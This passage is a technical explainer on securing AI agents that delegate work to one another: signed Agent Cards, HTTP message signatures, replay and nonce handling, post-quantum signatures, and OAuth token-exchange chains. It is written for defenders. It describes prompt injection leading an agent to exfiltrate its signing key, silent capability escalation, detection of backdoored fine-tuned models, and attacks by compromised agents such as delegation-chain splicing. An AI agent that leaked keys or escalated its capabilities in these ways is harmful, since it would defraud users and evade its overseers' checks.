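5. It adds the encoded header and the signature to the card.

The signature is "detached" because it does not include a second copy of the card.

The canonical form matters because a signature covers exact bytes. `{"name": "Lisbon Stays", "description": "Books hotels"}` and `{"description":"Books hotels","name":"Lisbon Stays"}` mean the same thing but have different hashes, and only the second is canonical. The documentation for *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a software library, notes that Rust and Python order fields differently, so without a canonical form their signatures would not match. But the canonical form doesn't specify which fields to include. If one program drops a default value that another keeps, one will reject a genuine card from the other.

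To check the card, Maya's assistant sets the signatures aside, repeats the canonical step, finds the public key and verifies the signature. It must be careful with the header, because an attacker may have written it. In one well-known attack, the attacker changes the algorithm in the header to one that uses a shared secret, and a careless program then uses the public key, which everybody has, as the secret. *Card Signing*, from the documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, therefore tells developers to accept only a fixed list of algorithms. The web address for the keys is just as risky, because an attacker can sign a false card and include the address of their own keys. The assistant should therefore fetch keys only from an address it already associates with the booking company.

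According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, the specification lets publishers choose whether to sign their cards and recommends that clients verify any signatures they find. Requiring signatures would exclude older cards and burden companies whose agents already authenticate each other another way. But if a client checks signatures only when they are present, an attacker can easily avoid the check by deleting the signature. AG2 prevents this by rejecting every unsigned card once a developer turns verification on.

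After verifying a signature, the assistant must still decide whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key, which Ghumare describes as a separate decision. In an extreme case, a card is signed with a test key from a published internet standard. The standard also prints the private key, so anyone can produce a valid signature with it. Lumar's *A2A agent card* documents an automated check for such cards. The assistant needs its own list of accepted signers and a way to remove signers from it.

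A card's signature covers the text of the card, including the agent's address, but not the messages that the agent at that address later sends or receives. The publisher may keep the card's signing key offline and never use it for calls. In Ghumare's sample call, the client authenticates with a bearer token. The request for $380 needs its own signature, which the payment agent can check against the booking agent's key.

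An attacker could also misuse an old card. The header in AG2's example has no expiry date, so a card from last year still verifies as long as the assistant accepts the key. If the booking company has since given up the address on that card, an attacker could take over the address and send the old card to Maya's assistant.

According to AG2's documentation, its server signs the card only after filling in the last fields, and signs again if the operator's code changes the card for a particular request. During a key change, the server can attach signatures from both the old and new keys, and a client that trusts either one will accept the card. But the error message is the same whether somebody altered the card, used an unknown key or chose a forbidden algorithm, so an operator can't tell from it whether a failure is an attack or a mistake.

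### Where to keep the private key

The simplest place to keep an agent's private key is in the memory of the program that runs the agent. Signing there is fast and doesn't depend on another service. But if the agent can read files or run commands, planted instructions might lead it to find the key and send it to an attacker. The attacker could then sign requests from anywhere until receivers stopped accepting that key.

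The alternative is a separate service that keeps the key and returns signatures on request. AG2 advises developers, where possible, to keep the card's signing key out of the program that answers requests, either by loading it from a secret store or by using a key management service. A key management service can offer more protection because it can sign without releasing the key, whereas a key loaded from a secret store ends up in the memory of the program that loads it.

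A separate signing service has few drawbacks for cards, which seldom change. It has more for calls, because each signature adds a network round trip and an outage stops the agent from acting. The service also becomes an attractive target for attackers if it holds the keys of many agents.

A signing service doesn't stop an intruder who controls the booking agent from asking for signatures. If it signs whatever it receives, it is a confused deputy. To limit the damage, the service would have to interpret requests well enough to refuse a payment above $400, and it should keep a log that the agent can't edit. Unlike with a copied key, the operator can end the misuse by shutting the agent out.

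Some commercial platforms have begun to separate agents from their credentials. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) reported in June on an Anthropic vault that stores API keys without ever showing them to agents in readable form. The same product now issues Workload Authorization Grants from a vault, so a long-running agent can reach an MCP server without a stored API key.

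### When the agent changes and its certificate does not

A certificate records a decision about an agent as it was on a particular day. Suppose the booking company gets a certificate for an agent that can search for hotels and reserve rooms, and a month later an engineer gives it a tool for sending email. The agent's name and key haven't changed, so the certificate remains valid, although whoever approved the agent never considered email. Ziling Zhou (2026) calls this silent capability escalation in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*. It can also happen without an engineer, when an agent picks up tools by itself through MCP or a plugin marketplace. Replacing the agent's model raises the same problem.

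Zhou's remedy is to put the model's name and version in the certificate, along with a hash of the agent's tools. The hash covers a list, the manifest, that gives each tool's identifier, version, permissions and a hash of its code:

H = SHA-256(canonical form of the manifest)

Before granting access, the verifier computes the hash of the agent's current tools and compares it with H. Adding a tool changes the hash, and so does replacing a tool's code while keeping its name and version. Conversations and user preferences are not part of the manifest, so ordinary use leaves the certificate valid. If the tools change, a person or organisation has to authorise the agent again.

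Besides making this comparison, the verifier follows the signatures back to a trusted authority, confirms that no agent has wider limits than the one that certified it, checks that the agent's trust level is high enough for the access it wants, and looks for cancellations. In Zhou's prototype, verifying the certificate chain took about 0.1 milliseconds.

Zhou tested the whole system, which also keeps signed logs, on five agents that carried out research tasks together. The system added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds. It detected all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 runs without attacks. The OAuth setup that Zhou used for comparison detected none of the attacks, but this means little because Zhou chose attacks on properties that OAuth was not designed to check.

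Zhou's procedure takes the agent's current list of tools as an input, so it depends on whoever reports that list, which is a harder problem. Within one company, a proxy between the agent and its tools can supply the list, and Zhou built a demonstration of one. But the payment agent can't see the booking agent's tools, because A2A treats other agents as opaque. A dishonest operator could send the old list. Between companies, the hash is therefore mainly a signed promise about the agent's tools. It may help to assign blame afterwards, but it can't prove that the promise is true.

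Closed-source tools weaken the check further. Zhou can hash only their public description, so a provider can change the code behind it unnoticed. A model hosted on somebody else's servers can also change while keeping its name. For these cases, Zhou proposes rerunning recorded inputs through the declared model and comparing the outputs. If *n* randomly chosen checks all match, then with 99% confidence the outputs differ on at most 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*) of similar inputs, or 4.5% for 100 checks. An agent that misbehaves only for one particular hotel could stay within that margin.

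Zhou's experiments were more encouraging. When Zhou fine-tuned three models to contain hidden backdoors, the replay check caught at least 90% of them in every configuration, because the training had also changed how the models worded ordinary answers. False alarms may be the greater problem, since a model's answers can vary even with randomness set to zero. On a scale where 1 means identical text, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 against its own earlier answers, but Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.169. Zhou's best threshold for telling models apart was 0.146, just below Kimi's score, so an honest agent that used Kimi would probably fail often.

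The basic version also requires the operator to reveal an agent's full list of tools, because a verifier needs it to compute the hash. A company may not want competitors to know what its agents use. Zhou offers a version based on BBS+ signatures, which let an agent prove selected facts about its certificate without showing the rest. Verification then takes 13.8 milliseconds instead of about 0.1.

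Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools that update weekly needs about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls the overhead negligible. That is true of computing time, but if a person had to authorise each change, one agent would generate about 520 approval requests a year, and people who approve that many soon stop reading them. To reduce the load, Zhou suggests certificates that renew automatically and cover a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool. This weakens the protection, because new code can again reach the agent without anyone reviewing it.

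## Signing and checking a single call

Once the payment agent has the booking agent's public key, the booking agent can sign its request for $380. Agents send most of their calls over HTTP, usually inside TLS, which encrypts each connection but doesn't stop a gateway from rewriting what it forwards. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), which the IETF published as RFC 9421, defines a signature that travels with the message.

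A signature over the raw bytes of an HTTP request would often fail even if nobody had tampered with the request. Proxies, the machines that forward requests, may reorder headers, merge repeated ones or convert the request to another version of HTTP. Under RFC 9421, the signature covers a text that sets out the important parts of the request in a fixed layout. The sender and the receiver each produce this text from their own copy of the request.

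### Signing the request for $380

Suppose the payment agent receives calls at the host `pay.example`. The unsigned request looks like this:

```
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Host: pay.example
Content-Type: application/json

{"payment_id":"lis-4471","amount":"380.00","currency":"USD","payee":"PT-0042"}
```

`POST` is the method, or kind of request, and `/payments` is the path. The last line is the body. The booking agent signs the request in five steps.

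1. It hashes the body with SHA-256 and puts the result in a header named `Content-Digest`. RFC 9421 has no direct way to sign a body, so the signature covers this header.
2. It chooses the parts of the request to sign, here the method, the host, the path and the body digest.
3. It adds the creation time, an expiry time, the name of its key and a nonce, a random value that it will never use again.
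4. It writes all of this out as the signature base, the text that it will sign.
5. It signs the signature base with its private key and attaches the result to the request.

The signature base has one line for each part of the request and a last line for the signature's details. `BODY_HASH` stands for the real 44-character hash.

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": pay.example
"@path": /payments
"content-digest": sha-256=:BODY_HASH:
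"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-digest");created=1796205600;expires=1796205900;nonce="k7Qp2mX9vLr4TzBd";keyid="booking-1"
```

`@authority` is the standard's name for the host. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970 and stand for 10:00:00 and 10:05:00 UTC on 2 December 2026. Because the last line is part of the signed text, an attacker can't extend the expiry time or shorten the list of signed parts without invalidating the signature.

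The booking agent doesn't send the signature base. It sends the original request with three more headers, from which the payment agent can rebuild the base:

```
Content-Digest: sha-256=:BODY_HASH:
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-digest");created=1796205600;expires=1796205900;nonce="k7Qp2mX9vLr4TzBd";keyid="booking-1"
Signature: sig1=:SIGNATURE:
```

Anything outside the list can be changed without invalidating the signature. In an example from Backman and colleagues, somebody adds a parameter to the end of a signed request's address, and the signature remains valid because it covers the path but not the query, the part after the question mark. If the payment agent acted on `/payments?tip=100`, any proxy could add the tip. The booking agent should sign the query as well, or the payment agent should refuse requests that have one. Similarly, if the signature doesn't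 cover the header that carries evidence of Maya's authority, somebody could replace her grant with another customer's.

### What the payment agent has to check

RFC 9421 leaves each service to decide which parts of a request the caller must sign, which algorithms to accept and where to find keys. A service could safely check the $380 request in the following order.

1. Require a signature. The request is still valid HTTP without one, so if the payment agent accepts unsigned requests, an attacker can delete the signature and change anything.
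2. Check that the signature covers the method, host, path and body digest, and that it includes both times and a nonce. RFC 9421 allows a signature that covers no part of the request. An attacker who intercepted one before it arrived could attach it to any request, and its nonce would still be new.
3. Check the times. Otherwise an attacker can resend the request next month, after the payment agent has forgotten the nonce.
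4. Look up the key name in the payment agent's own records, and confirm that the key belongs to the booking agent and is still in use. Otherwise an attacker can sign with their own key.
5. Use the algorithm recorded for that key. Otherwise an attacker can choose a weaker one, or use the public key as a shared secret, as with Agent Cards.
6. Compare the host in the request with the payment agent's own name, taken from its configuration. Otherwise an attacker can forward a request that the booking agent signed for a different payment service.
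7. Rebuild the signature base from the request that arrived, and verify the signature. Otherwise anyone who knows the booking agent's key name can forge a request.
8. Hash the body and compare the result with `Content-Digest`. Otherwise an attacker can change $380 to $880 and leave the header alone, and the signature will still verify.
9. Look up the nonce and record it if it is new. Otherwise an attacker can send a copy within five minutes, and the hotel gets paid twice.

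The payment agent checks the nonce last because, if it recorded nonces before verifying signatures, a stranger could fill its memory with invented ones.

A request that passes all nine checks may still exceed what Maya allowed. *Signing the Agentic Web*, a blog post by the cryptographic software vendor wolfSSL, lists permission, intent and the agent's legitimacy among the things that RFC 9421 doesn't provide.

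It's easy to switch these checks off without noticing, because a correctly signed request succeeds whether or not anybody verifies it. Backman and colleagues therefore recommend testing with invalid signatures too. They also describe how an attacker on the route might get the checks removed by repeatedly altering a signed header. Honest requests then fail, and the service's staff may turn verification off or stop requiring that header to get the system working again.

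*WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) adapts RFC 9421 for software with a workload identity. The October draft forbids a server from revealing in an error message whether it rejected the identity credential or the signature. This gives attackers less information, but honest developers also learn little from the reply, so the operator needs a private log with the real reason.

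### Replay in numbers

Suppose an attacker who controls a gateway copies the request at 10:00:10. The signature expires at 10:05:00, so the copy stays valid for 290 seconds. If the recipient keeps no record of nonces, the attacker could send the copy once a second and order 290 extra payments, worth $110,200 in total.

The 300-second lifetime also determines how many nonces the payment agent has to store. At 1,000 calls a second, it must hold 300,000. In practice it needs to hold more, because computers' clocks disagree. Suppose it tolerates a difference of 60 seconds either way. If a caller's clock is a minute fast, its request is dated a minute in the future, and the payment agent will accept copies until a minute after the stated expiry. The agent must therefore keep nonces for up to 60 + 300 + 60 = 420 seconds, which means holding 420,000 of them. At 16 characters each, they take up only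 about 6.7 megabytes before overhead.

The nonces have to be random enough that honest callers rarely pick the same one. Salowey and Sheffer require at least 64 random bits and recommend 96. The chance that any two of *n* random 64-bit nonces match is roughly *n*² / 2⁶⁵, or about one in 200 million for 420,000 nonces. The payment agent can reduce conflicts further by storing each nonce with the caller's key name, so that nonces from different callers never conflict.

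A restart is more dangerous. If the payment agent keeps its nonces only in memory and restarts at 10:01, it loses its record of the $380 request, and an attacker can replay the copy for the next four minutes. To prevent this, the agent can write each nonce to disk before paying, or it can refuse any signature created before the restart and let honest callers sign again. With a clock tolerance of 60 seconds, the second approach needs a cut-off one minute after the restart, because a caller with a fast clock may have stamped 10:02 on a request that was completed before the restart. The agent would then refuse requests from callers with accurate clocks for the first minute.

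Large services run several servers, which causes a similar problem. Suppose the payment company has four, each with its own list of nonces, and a load balancer sends each request to one at random. The original request reaches one server, so a copy has a three in four chance of reaching a server that has no record of its nonce. An attacker who keeps trying can get three more payments through, so the hotel receives $1,520 in total.

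The servers can prevent this by sharing one list. They must look up the nonce and record it in a single operation, because otherwise two copies that arrive at the same moment can both appear new. The shared list can also fail, so the company has to decide in advance whether it would then stop paying or risk paying twice.

Salowey and Sheffer don't require servers to share a list, and they acknowledge that a replay to another server can still succeed. They leave replay protection out of their formal security goals because it is hard to coordinate across many machines. This may be acceptable for a request that reads a hotel's prices, but it seems too weak for payments.

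The payment agent can also choose the nonce itself. RFC 9421 lets a receiver send back a header requesting a new signature with a particular nonce. The payment agent would keep a list of the nonces it has issued and cross each one off when a caller uses it. After a restart the list is empty, so copies of old requests fail, but so do legitimate requests still in transit. A server that didn't issue the nonce would also refuse the request. These failures are inconvenient but don't cause duplicate payments. This method adds a round trip before each call.

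No nonce scheme catches a duplicate request that an agent signs in good faith. If the connection drops before the booking agent receives confirmation of the payment, it may sign a second request with a new nonce, and that request will pass every check. The example therefore has a `payment_id` in its body. The payment agent should keep that identifier with its payment records long after the nonce has expired, and answer a repeat with the original result. Receivers of A2A notifications also have to handle repeats safely because, as Ghumare notes, the protocol requires an agent to attempt delivery of each notification at least once and allows it to deliver the same one twice.

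### Signing the answer

The booking agent also needs to know whether a reply of "paid" is genuine. The payment agent can sign its response together with the method, path and body digest of the request it is answering. The booking agent keeps its request so that it can check these details. Without this link, an attacker could present a genuine reply about one payment as the answer to another.

Backman and colleagues explain why signing only the bytes of the request's signature does not securely tie a reply to that request, even though those bytes seem to stand for everything the signature covered. An attacker intercepts the booking agent's request and writes a different one. With some algorithms, the attacker can then construct a key pair for which the intercepted signature is valid on the new request. The payment agent answers the new request, and its signed reply includes the same signature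 bytes. When the attacker passes the reply on, the booking agent finds its own signature in it and wrongly concludes that the payment agent answered its original request.

In Salowey and Sheffer's version, every signed response repeats the request's nonce, and a caller can require a signed response by setting a flag in its own signature. Without the flag, a gateway can strip the signature from a response, and the caller has to accept it as an ordinary unsigned one. If the flag is set and the server can't sign, for example because it is sending a stream of updates, it must return an error. An A2A agent that follows a long task through a stream may therefore have to do without signed updates.

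### Other ways to tie a call to a key

The main alternatives protect less of the request or work at a different layer. They are easiest to compare in a case where the request passes through a gateway that decrypts it and somebody there changes $380 to $880.

In mutual TLS, the caller presents a certificate and proves that it holds the private key, whereas in ordinary TLS only the server does. RFC 8705 connects this to OAuth by putting a hash of the caller's certificate in the access token, so that a stolen token is useless without the certificate's private key. Mutual TLS protects everything sent over the connection, including the body, without a separate signature for each request. But if a call passes through a gateway, the protection ends there. Kasselman and colleagues consider mutual TLS well suited to internal networks where both ends hold short-lived workload identities, and less suited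 to calls that pass through gateways or load balancers.

The gateway can pass on the caller's certificate. In an example in an appendix to RFC 9421, a gateway copies the certificate into a header and signs that header with its own key. The payment agent then knows which certificate the gateway saw. It still has to trust the gateway about the rest of the call, because the gateway can write $880 and sign that too.

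DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), defined in RFC 9449, works above the connection. With each request, the caller sends a small token signed with the key that the access token identifies. This signed token, called a proof, contains the method, the address without its query, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. The proof passes through gateways intact, but it doesn't cover the request body, so it wouldn't reveal the change to $880.

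Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*, propose a similar proof for workloads. The proof contains the intended receiver, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the agent's identity credential. It must also contain hashes of any other tokens in the request that carry a user's authority, which would tie evidence about Maya to this particular call. They say the proof does not protect against an "actively malicious middle box". They also forbid software from logging raw proofs by default, because someone who reads the log quickly enough might replay one.

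The August draft by Kasselman and colleagues puts the proof in the `Authorization` header, where A2A callers often put a bearer token. HTTP allows only one set of credentials there, so a caller can't send both. This is deliberate, because if a server accepted a bearer token alongside the proof, an attacker could steal the token. Their March draft described a separate header for the proof, so software written to that draft needs changing.

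Salowey and Sheffer's HTTP signatures cover the body and differ from the worked example mainly in how they name the receiver. Gateways often replace a public host name with an internal one, which would break a signature over the host, so Salowey and Sheffer's draft leaves the host out and puts the intended receiver in a signed parameter. The payment agent compares that value character by character with a list in its configuration, so an extra slash at the end causes a rejection. A service that uses plain RFC 9421 can instead rebuild the signature base with the public host name from its configuration, or have the gateway check the original signature and add its own. A gateway can also break verification by recompressing the body, which changes its digest.

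The last option is to sign the body. RFC 7515 defines JSON Web Signature, and RFC 8785 defines the canonical form of JSON that publishers also use for Agent Cards. The signature stays with the data when software removes it from the HTTP request, queues it or saves it in a database, which makes the signature convenient evidence. But it doesn't cover the method, host or path unless the booking agent copies them into the body. Backman and colleagues point out that the receiver then has to check that the copies match the real request.

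RFC 8785 treats every number as a floating-point value, which can't represent all integers above about nine quadrillion. So the account numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 have the same canonical form, and therefore the same signature. If the payment software reads the exact digits from the original text, an attacker could swap one account for the other. Writing account numbers and amounts as text in quotation marks avoids this.

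| Method | What the key is tied to | What survives the gateway | Reveals the change to $880 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | The connection, and the access token under RFC 8705 | Only what the gateway reports | No |
| DPoP | Method, address without query, time, access token | The whole proof | No |
| WIMSE proof token | Receiver, expiry, identity credential, other tokens | The whole proof | No |
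| HTTP Message Signatures | Whatever parts the caller lists | The signature, unless the gateway changes a listed part | Yes, if the list includes the body digest |
| WIMSE HTTP signatures | Method, path, query, receiver, identity credential, body digest | The signature, even if the host changes | Yes |
| Signed JSON body | The contents of the body | The signature, also in queues and storage | Yes |

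A payment between companies needs one of the methods in the last three rows, because the amount is in the body. None of the six methods replaces TLS, because a signature does not encrypt the request and an eavesdropper could copy all of it.

### Who signs calls today

Signed requests are older than AI agents. Amazon's cloud services have long used AWS Signature Version 4, which Backman and colleagues mention as a model. This scheme relies on a secret that Amazon shares with the customer, so it suits a customer and its provider better than two agents with no prior contact.

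The best-known use of RFC 9421 among agents is Web Bot Auth, which applies it to automated visitors to websites. Cloudflare promotes Web Bot Auth, and an IETF working group is developing it. The operator publishes its public keys under its web domain, and each request includes a signature and a header with that domain. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests this way. The basic design requires the signature to cover the host but not the body. That is enough for a hotel's website to recognise a visitor and let it read a page, but not to protect a payment amount in the body.

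The Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project, builds on decentralized identifiers. In its original login scheme, the calling agent signs a nonce, the time, the service's domain and the agent's own identifier. The service looks up the agent's public key, checks the signature and returns a bearer access token for later calls. The $380 request would probably be one of those later calls, so it would depend on that token.

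A2A doesn't require callers to sign requests. A caller has to meet the login requirements on the other agent's card, which may call for an API key, an OAuth token or mutual TLS. Each A2A message has an identifier, such as "msg-91" in Ghumare's example, but the sender chooses it and nothing protects it from change. Two companies can agree to add RFC 9421 signatures to A2A, but they would have to consider which form of A2A they use. In the REST form, sending a message and cancelling a task have different paths. In the JSON-RPC form, the operation's name is in the body, so the signature has to cover the body digest as well as the HTTP method and path. Otherwise, an attacker could turn one operation into another.

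Software support is new but growing. Salowey and Sheffer's draft lists two implementations, one from Cofide and one from a project named wimsey. wolfSSL is adding RFC 9421 to curl, a widely used command-line program for sending web requests, so that developers can sign a call with a few extra options. wolfSSL describes the agent projects built on the standard, including Vestauth, OpenBotAuth, AgentSign and Web Bot Auth, as early-stage.

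### Choosing a signature algorithm

RFC 9421 defines six algorithms. One of them, HMAC, uses a shared secret, so the payment agent could forge the booking agent's requests. The other five use key pairs: two versions of RSA, two of ECDSA, and Ed25519. wolfSSL favours Ed25519, whose public keys take 32 bytes and signatures 64, and considers its overhead low enough for every tool call an agent makes.

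ECDSA signatures can be just as short but carry two risks. Each signature needs a new secret random number, and a signer that uses the same number twice reveals its private key. Anyone can also turn a valid ECDSA signature into a different valid signature for the same text. A payment agent that detected repeated calls by comparing signatures would miss such a copy, which is a good reason to record each call's nonce instead.

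A sufficiently large quantum computer could break all five key-pair algorithms, and replacing them has recently become more urgent. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. Both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner.

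The statement names no algorithms, so an operator can't use it to choose among Ed25519, ECDSA and RSA. The operator can still prepare to replace whichever one it uses.

NIST has standardised two main replacements for signatures. ML-DSA (FIPS 204) relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA (FIPS 205) relies only on hash functions, which makes it the more conservative choice, but it signs much more slowly. Both have far larger signatures than Ed25519. The extra size adds up when one request carries several signatures, such as Maya's on her grant, the assistant's on the smaller grant and the booking agent's on the request. HTTP headers carry signatures as text, which makes them about a third longer.

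| Algorithm | One signature | Three signatures | Three signatures as header text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 192 bytes | 264 characters |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 7,260 bytes | 9,684 characters |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 23,568 bytes | 31,428 characters |

Many web servers limit the size of a header, and Apache's default limit is 8,190 bytes. One ML-DSA-44 signature fits, but three in the same header don't, and a single SLH-DSA-128s signature is too long at 10,476 characters. RFC 9421 allows a sender to spread signatures over several headers, although a proxy may merge them. Operators can raise the limits on their own servers but not on every gateway along the route. Signatures in the body avoid the problem, which is another advantage of signing the JSON itself.

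WIMSE requests already carry two signatures, the agent's on the request and the identity server's on the agent's credential. The credential also contains the agent's public key, which grows from 32 bytes to 1,312 with ML-DSA-44. The two signatures and the key would take up about 8,800 characters. They would fit under Apache's per-header limit only because they travel in two headers.

Some signatures need replacing sooner than others. A forged copy of the $380 request can't order a payment once the request has expired, so an operator can keep the old algorithm for such calls until shortly before somebody can break it, if the operator gets any warning. A signature that serves as evidence has to last for years, because anyone who later worked out Maya's private key could forge a grant dated 2026. The keys that certify other keys are also urgent because they take a long time to replace.

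A post-quantum algorithm isn't necessarily safe. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack didn't affect any production systems. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks this is the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms. Green says this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on.

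During the move from Ed25519 to ML-DSA-44, a booking agent can sign each request with both algorithms. The two signatures total 3,316 characters. Receivers that support only Ed25519 can still check that signature. But a receiver that accepts either signature is only as safe as the weaker algorithm, since an attacker who can break Ed25519 can forge that signature and leave out the other. As soon as the payment agent can verify ML-DSA-44, it should therefore record that the booking agent uses it and refuse any later request from that agent without an ML-DSA-44 signature.

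## Delegating through an authorization server

The payment agent needs evidence that Maya allowed the $380 payment, in addition to the booking agent's signature. An authorization server can supply this evidence in the access token that the booking agent sends with its call.

### Maya's own token and a token for her agent

When an agent uses a person's own token, the logs name only that person. In an example from Darinor, a web page tricks an agent into exporting a customer list at 2 a.m., and the company's security log records a legitimate export by an employee. In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, called for replacing this kind of impersonation with delegated authority.

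The standard method is token exchange, in which a program sends one token to an authorization server and gets a different one back. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, published by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues as RFC 8693 in January 2020, supports both impersonation and delegation. The server can limit an impersonation token to a narrow scope, a short lifetime or a single use. A delegation token has a subject field, `sub`, for Maya and an actor field, `act`, for the agent.

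A developer can end up with impersonation by accident. An exchange request must include a subject token, which represents Maya, but the actor token, which represents the agent, is optional. In the RFC's examples, a request without an actor token can only produce impersonation. Even when the agent sends both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new token names the actor.

### Two exchanges for the Lisbon booking

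Suppose all three companies in the example accept tokens from one authorization server, `as.example`. On Wednesday morning Maya logs in and approves the hotel booking. The server then gives the assistant a token about her that works only at that server. The rest of the process takes six steps.

1. The assistant sends the server Maya's token as the subject token and its own identity token as the actor token. It names the booking agent as the audience, meaning the intended receiver, and asks for authority to spend up to $400.
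2. The server checks both tokens. It also checks that the `may_act` field in Maya's token, which lists who may act for her, names the assistant, and that $400 is within her limit. It then issues a token for use at the booking agent.
3. The assistant sends the job to the booking agent with this token.
4. The booking agent finds a room. It sends the server the token it received as the subject token and its own identity token as the actor token, names the payment agent as the audience, and asks for $380.
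5. The server repeats its checks and issues a token for use at the payment agent.
6. The booking agent sends that token with its signed request for $380.

| Field | Maya's starting token | Token for the booking agent | Token for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | Maya | Maya | Maya |
| Actor (`act`) | None | Assistant | Booking agent, with the assistant nested inside |
| May act next (`may_act`) | Assistant | Booking agent | None |
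| Audience (`aud`) | Authorization server | Booking agent | Payment agent |
| Scope (`scope`) | `hotel.book hotel.pay` | `hotel.book hotel.pay` | `hotel.pay` |
| Spending limit | $600 | $400 | $380 |
| Expiry (`exp`), Wednesday | 11:00 | 10:30 | 10:05 |

The tokens here are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed sets of named fields. With the signature removed, the last one looks like this:

```
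{
  "iss": "https://as.example",
  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "https://pay.example",
  "scope": "hotel.pay",
  "exp": 1796205900,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "hotel_payment",
    "max_amount": "380.00",
    "currency": "USD",
    "city": "Lisbon, PT",
    "pay_before": "2026-12-04T18:00:00Z"
  }],
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The spending limit needs its own field because `scope` is only a list of words whose meaning each service defines. Another OAuth standard, RFC 9396 (Rich Authorization Requests), defines `authorization_details`. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, advises developers to describe permissions this way now because newer drafts for agents depend on it.

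The token expires at 10:05 on Wednesday, but Maya's permission lasts until 18:00 on Friday. The server keeps a record of her approval and can issue new tokens until then.

Much of the protection in this example comes from the server's policy, because RFC 8693 doesn't require a new token to carry less authority than the old one. It only suggests limiting scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, so Muruaga's complaint that token exchange doesn't enforce narrowing is correct. An agent can also carelessly request too much authority. If it requests `hotel.book` and `hotel.pay` and names both the booking agent and the payment agent as audiences, it is requesting both permissions at both agents.

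The server should also require agents to authenticate themselves when they request an exchange. Otherwise, a thief with one stolen token can exchange it for others. The new tokens are also bearer tokens unless the server ties them to a key, for example with DPoP.

### What the earlier actors prove

The outermost `act` field identifies the current actor, the booking agent. Each nested `act` field identifies an earlier actor, with the oldest nested deepest. The payment agent can read the history as "Maya, then the assistant, then the booking agent".

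Under RFC 8693, a receiver making an access decision must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors in the history are "informational only". The payment agent can therefore refuse a request because it distrusts the booking agent, but it can't refuse one or relax a check based on whether it trusts the assistant.

The assistant's nested entry also contains very little, because Jones and colleagues allow only identity information inside `act` and exclude audiences and expiry times. The payment agent can't learn from it that the assistant had a $400 limit, or check that the authority shrank at each step. It also can't conclude that the assistant chose this booking agent, because only the authorization server signed the token. Counting the entries isn't a reliable way to count the agents, since an agent that exchanges the same token twice, perhaps to change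 the audience, can appear twice.

### Chains joined from unrelated tokens

Nobody can edit the list of actors once the server has signed it, but a compromised agent may be able to get a false list signed. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up sent to the IETF's OAuth working group, explains how this splicing attack works.

Suppose an attacker controls the booking agent and a refund agent that works for another customer, Tom. The refund agent logs in to the authorization server under its own name and gets a genuine identity token. The booking agent then requests an exchange, with the token it received from Maya's assistant as the subject token and the refund agent's token as the actor token. Both signatures are valid, so if the server checks nothing else, it issues a token that lets the refund agent act for Maya. The recorded history runs from Maya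 to the assistant to the refund agent and omits the booking agent, which arranged the exchange.

The write-up answers the objection that receivers aren't supposed to rely on earlier actors by arguing that companies use the history in audits and compliance reports, where a false entry can put the blame on the wrong party. A better reply is that the false actor in the write-up's own example is the current one, which RFC 8693 tells receivers to take into account.

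It is less clear whether this is a flaw in the standard. RFC 8693 lets each server decide who may act for whom, and a server that lets any authenticated agent act for Maya has a bad policy. In the Lisbon example, the `may_act` field would stop the splice, because the token for the booking agent lists only the booking agent as the next actor, but that field is optional. The write-up analyzes the standard's text, with help from Claude and Gemini, and reports no attack on a running server. It cites a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's Entra ID, where a service failed to check which customer an actor token came from. That was a different error, though it shows how serious such errors can be.

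Each proposed fix has a gap. Enforcing `may_act` doesn't help if the listed agent is compromised. On the mailing list, Ayesha asked whether a server needs to check both `may_act` and the audience. An audience check alone wouldn't stop this splice, because the booking agent is the rightful audience of the token it misuses. Giving every step in the chain an audience that must match the next actor would require a change to RFC 8693, which currently excludes audiences from `act`. Servers could also sign a receipt for each exchange, or keep their own record of delegations and compare incoming chains with it. Until something like this is in place, an auditor shouldn't treat nested actors as proof of who delegated to whom.

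Several drafts try to make the history reliable. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six formats. In the verified formats, each actor signs a proof of its own step, while the others only declare the chain. The formats also differ in how much of the chain the receiver sees, since a booking company, for example, may not want to reveal its suppliers. An April version, *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), specifies when receivers may treat nested actors as authoritative. *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026) adds a separate `delegation_chain` field with a more detailed history. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes one format for actors across several kinds of token, but leaves the policy on who may act to each deployment, so the splice remains possible.

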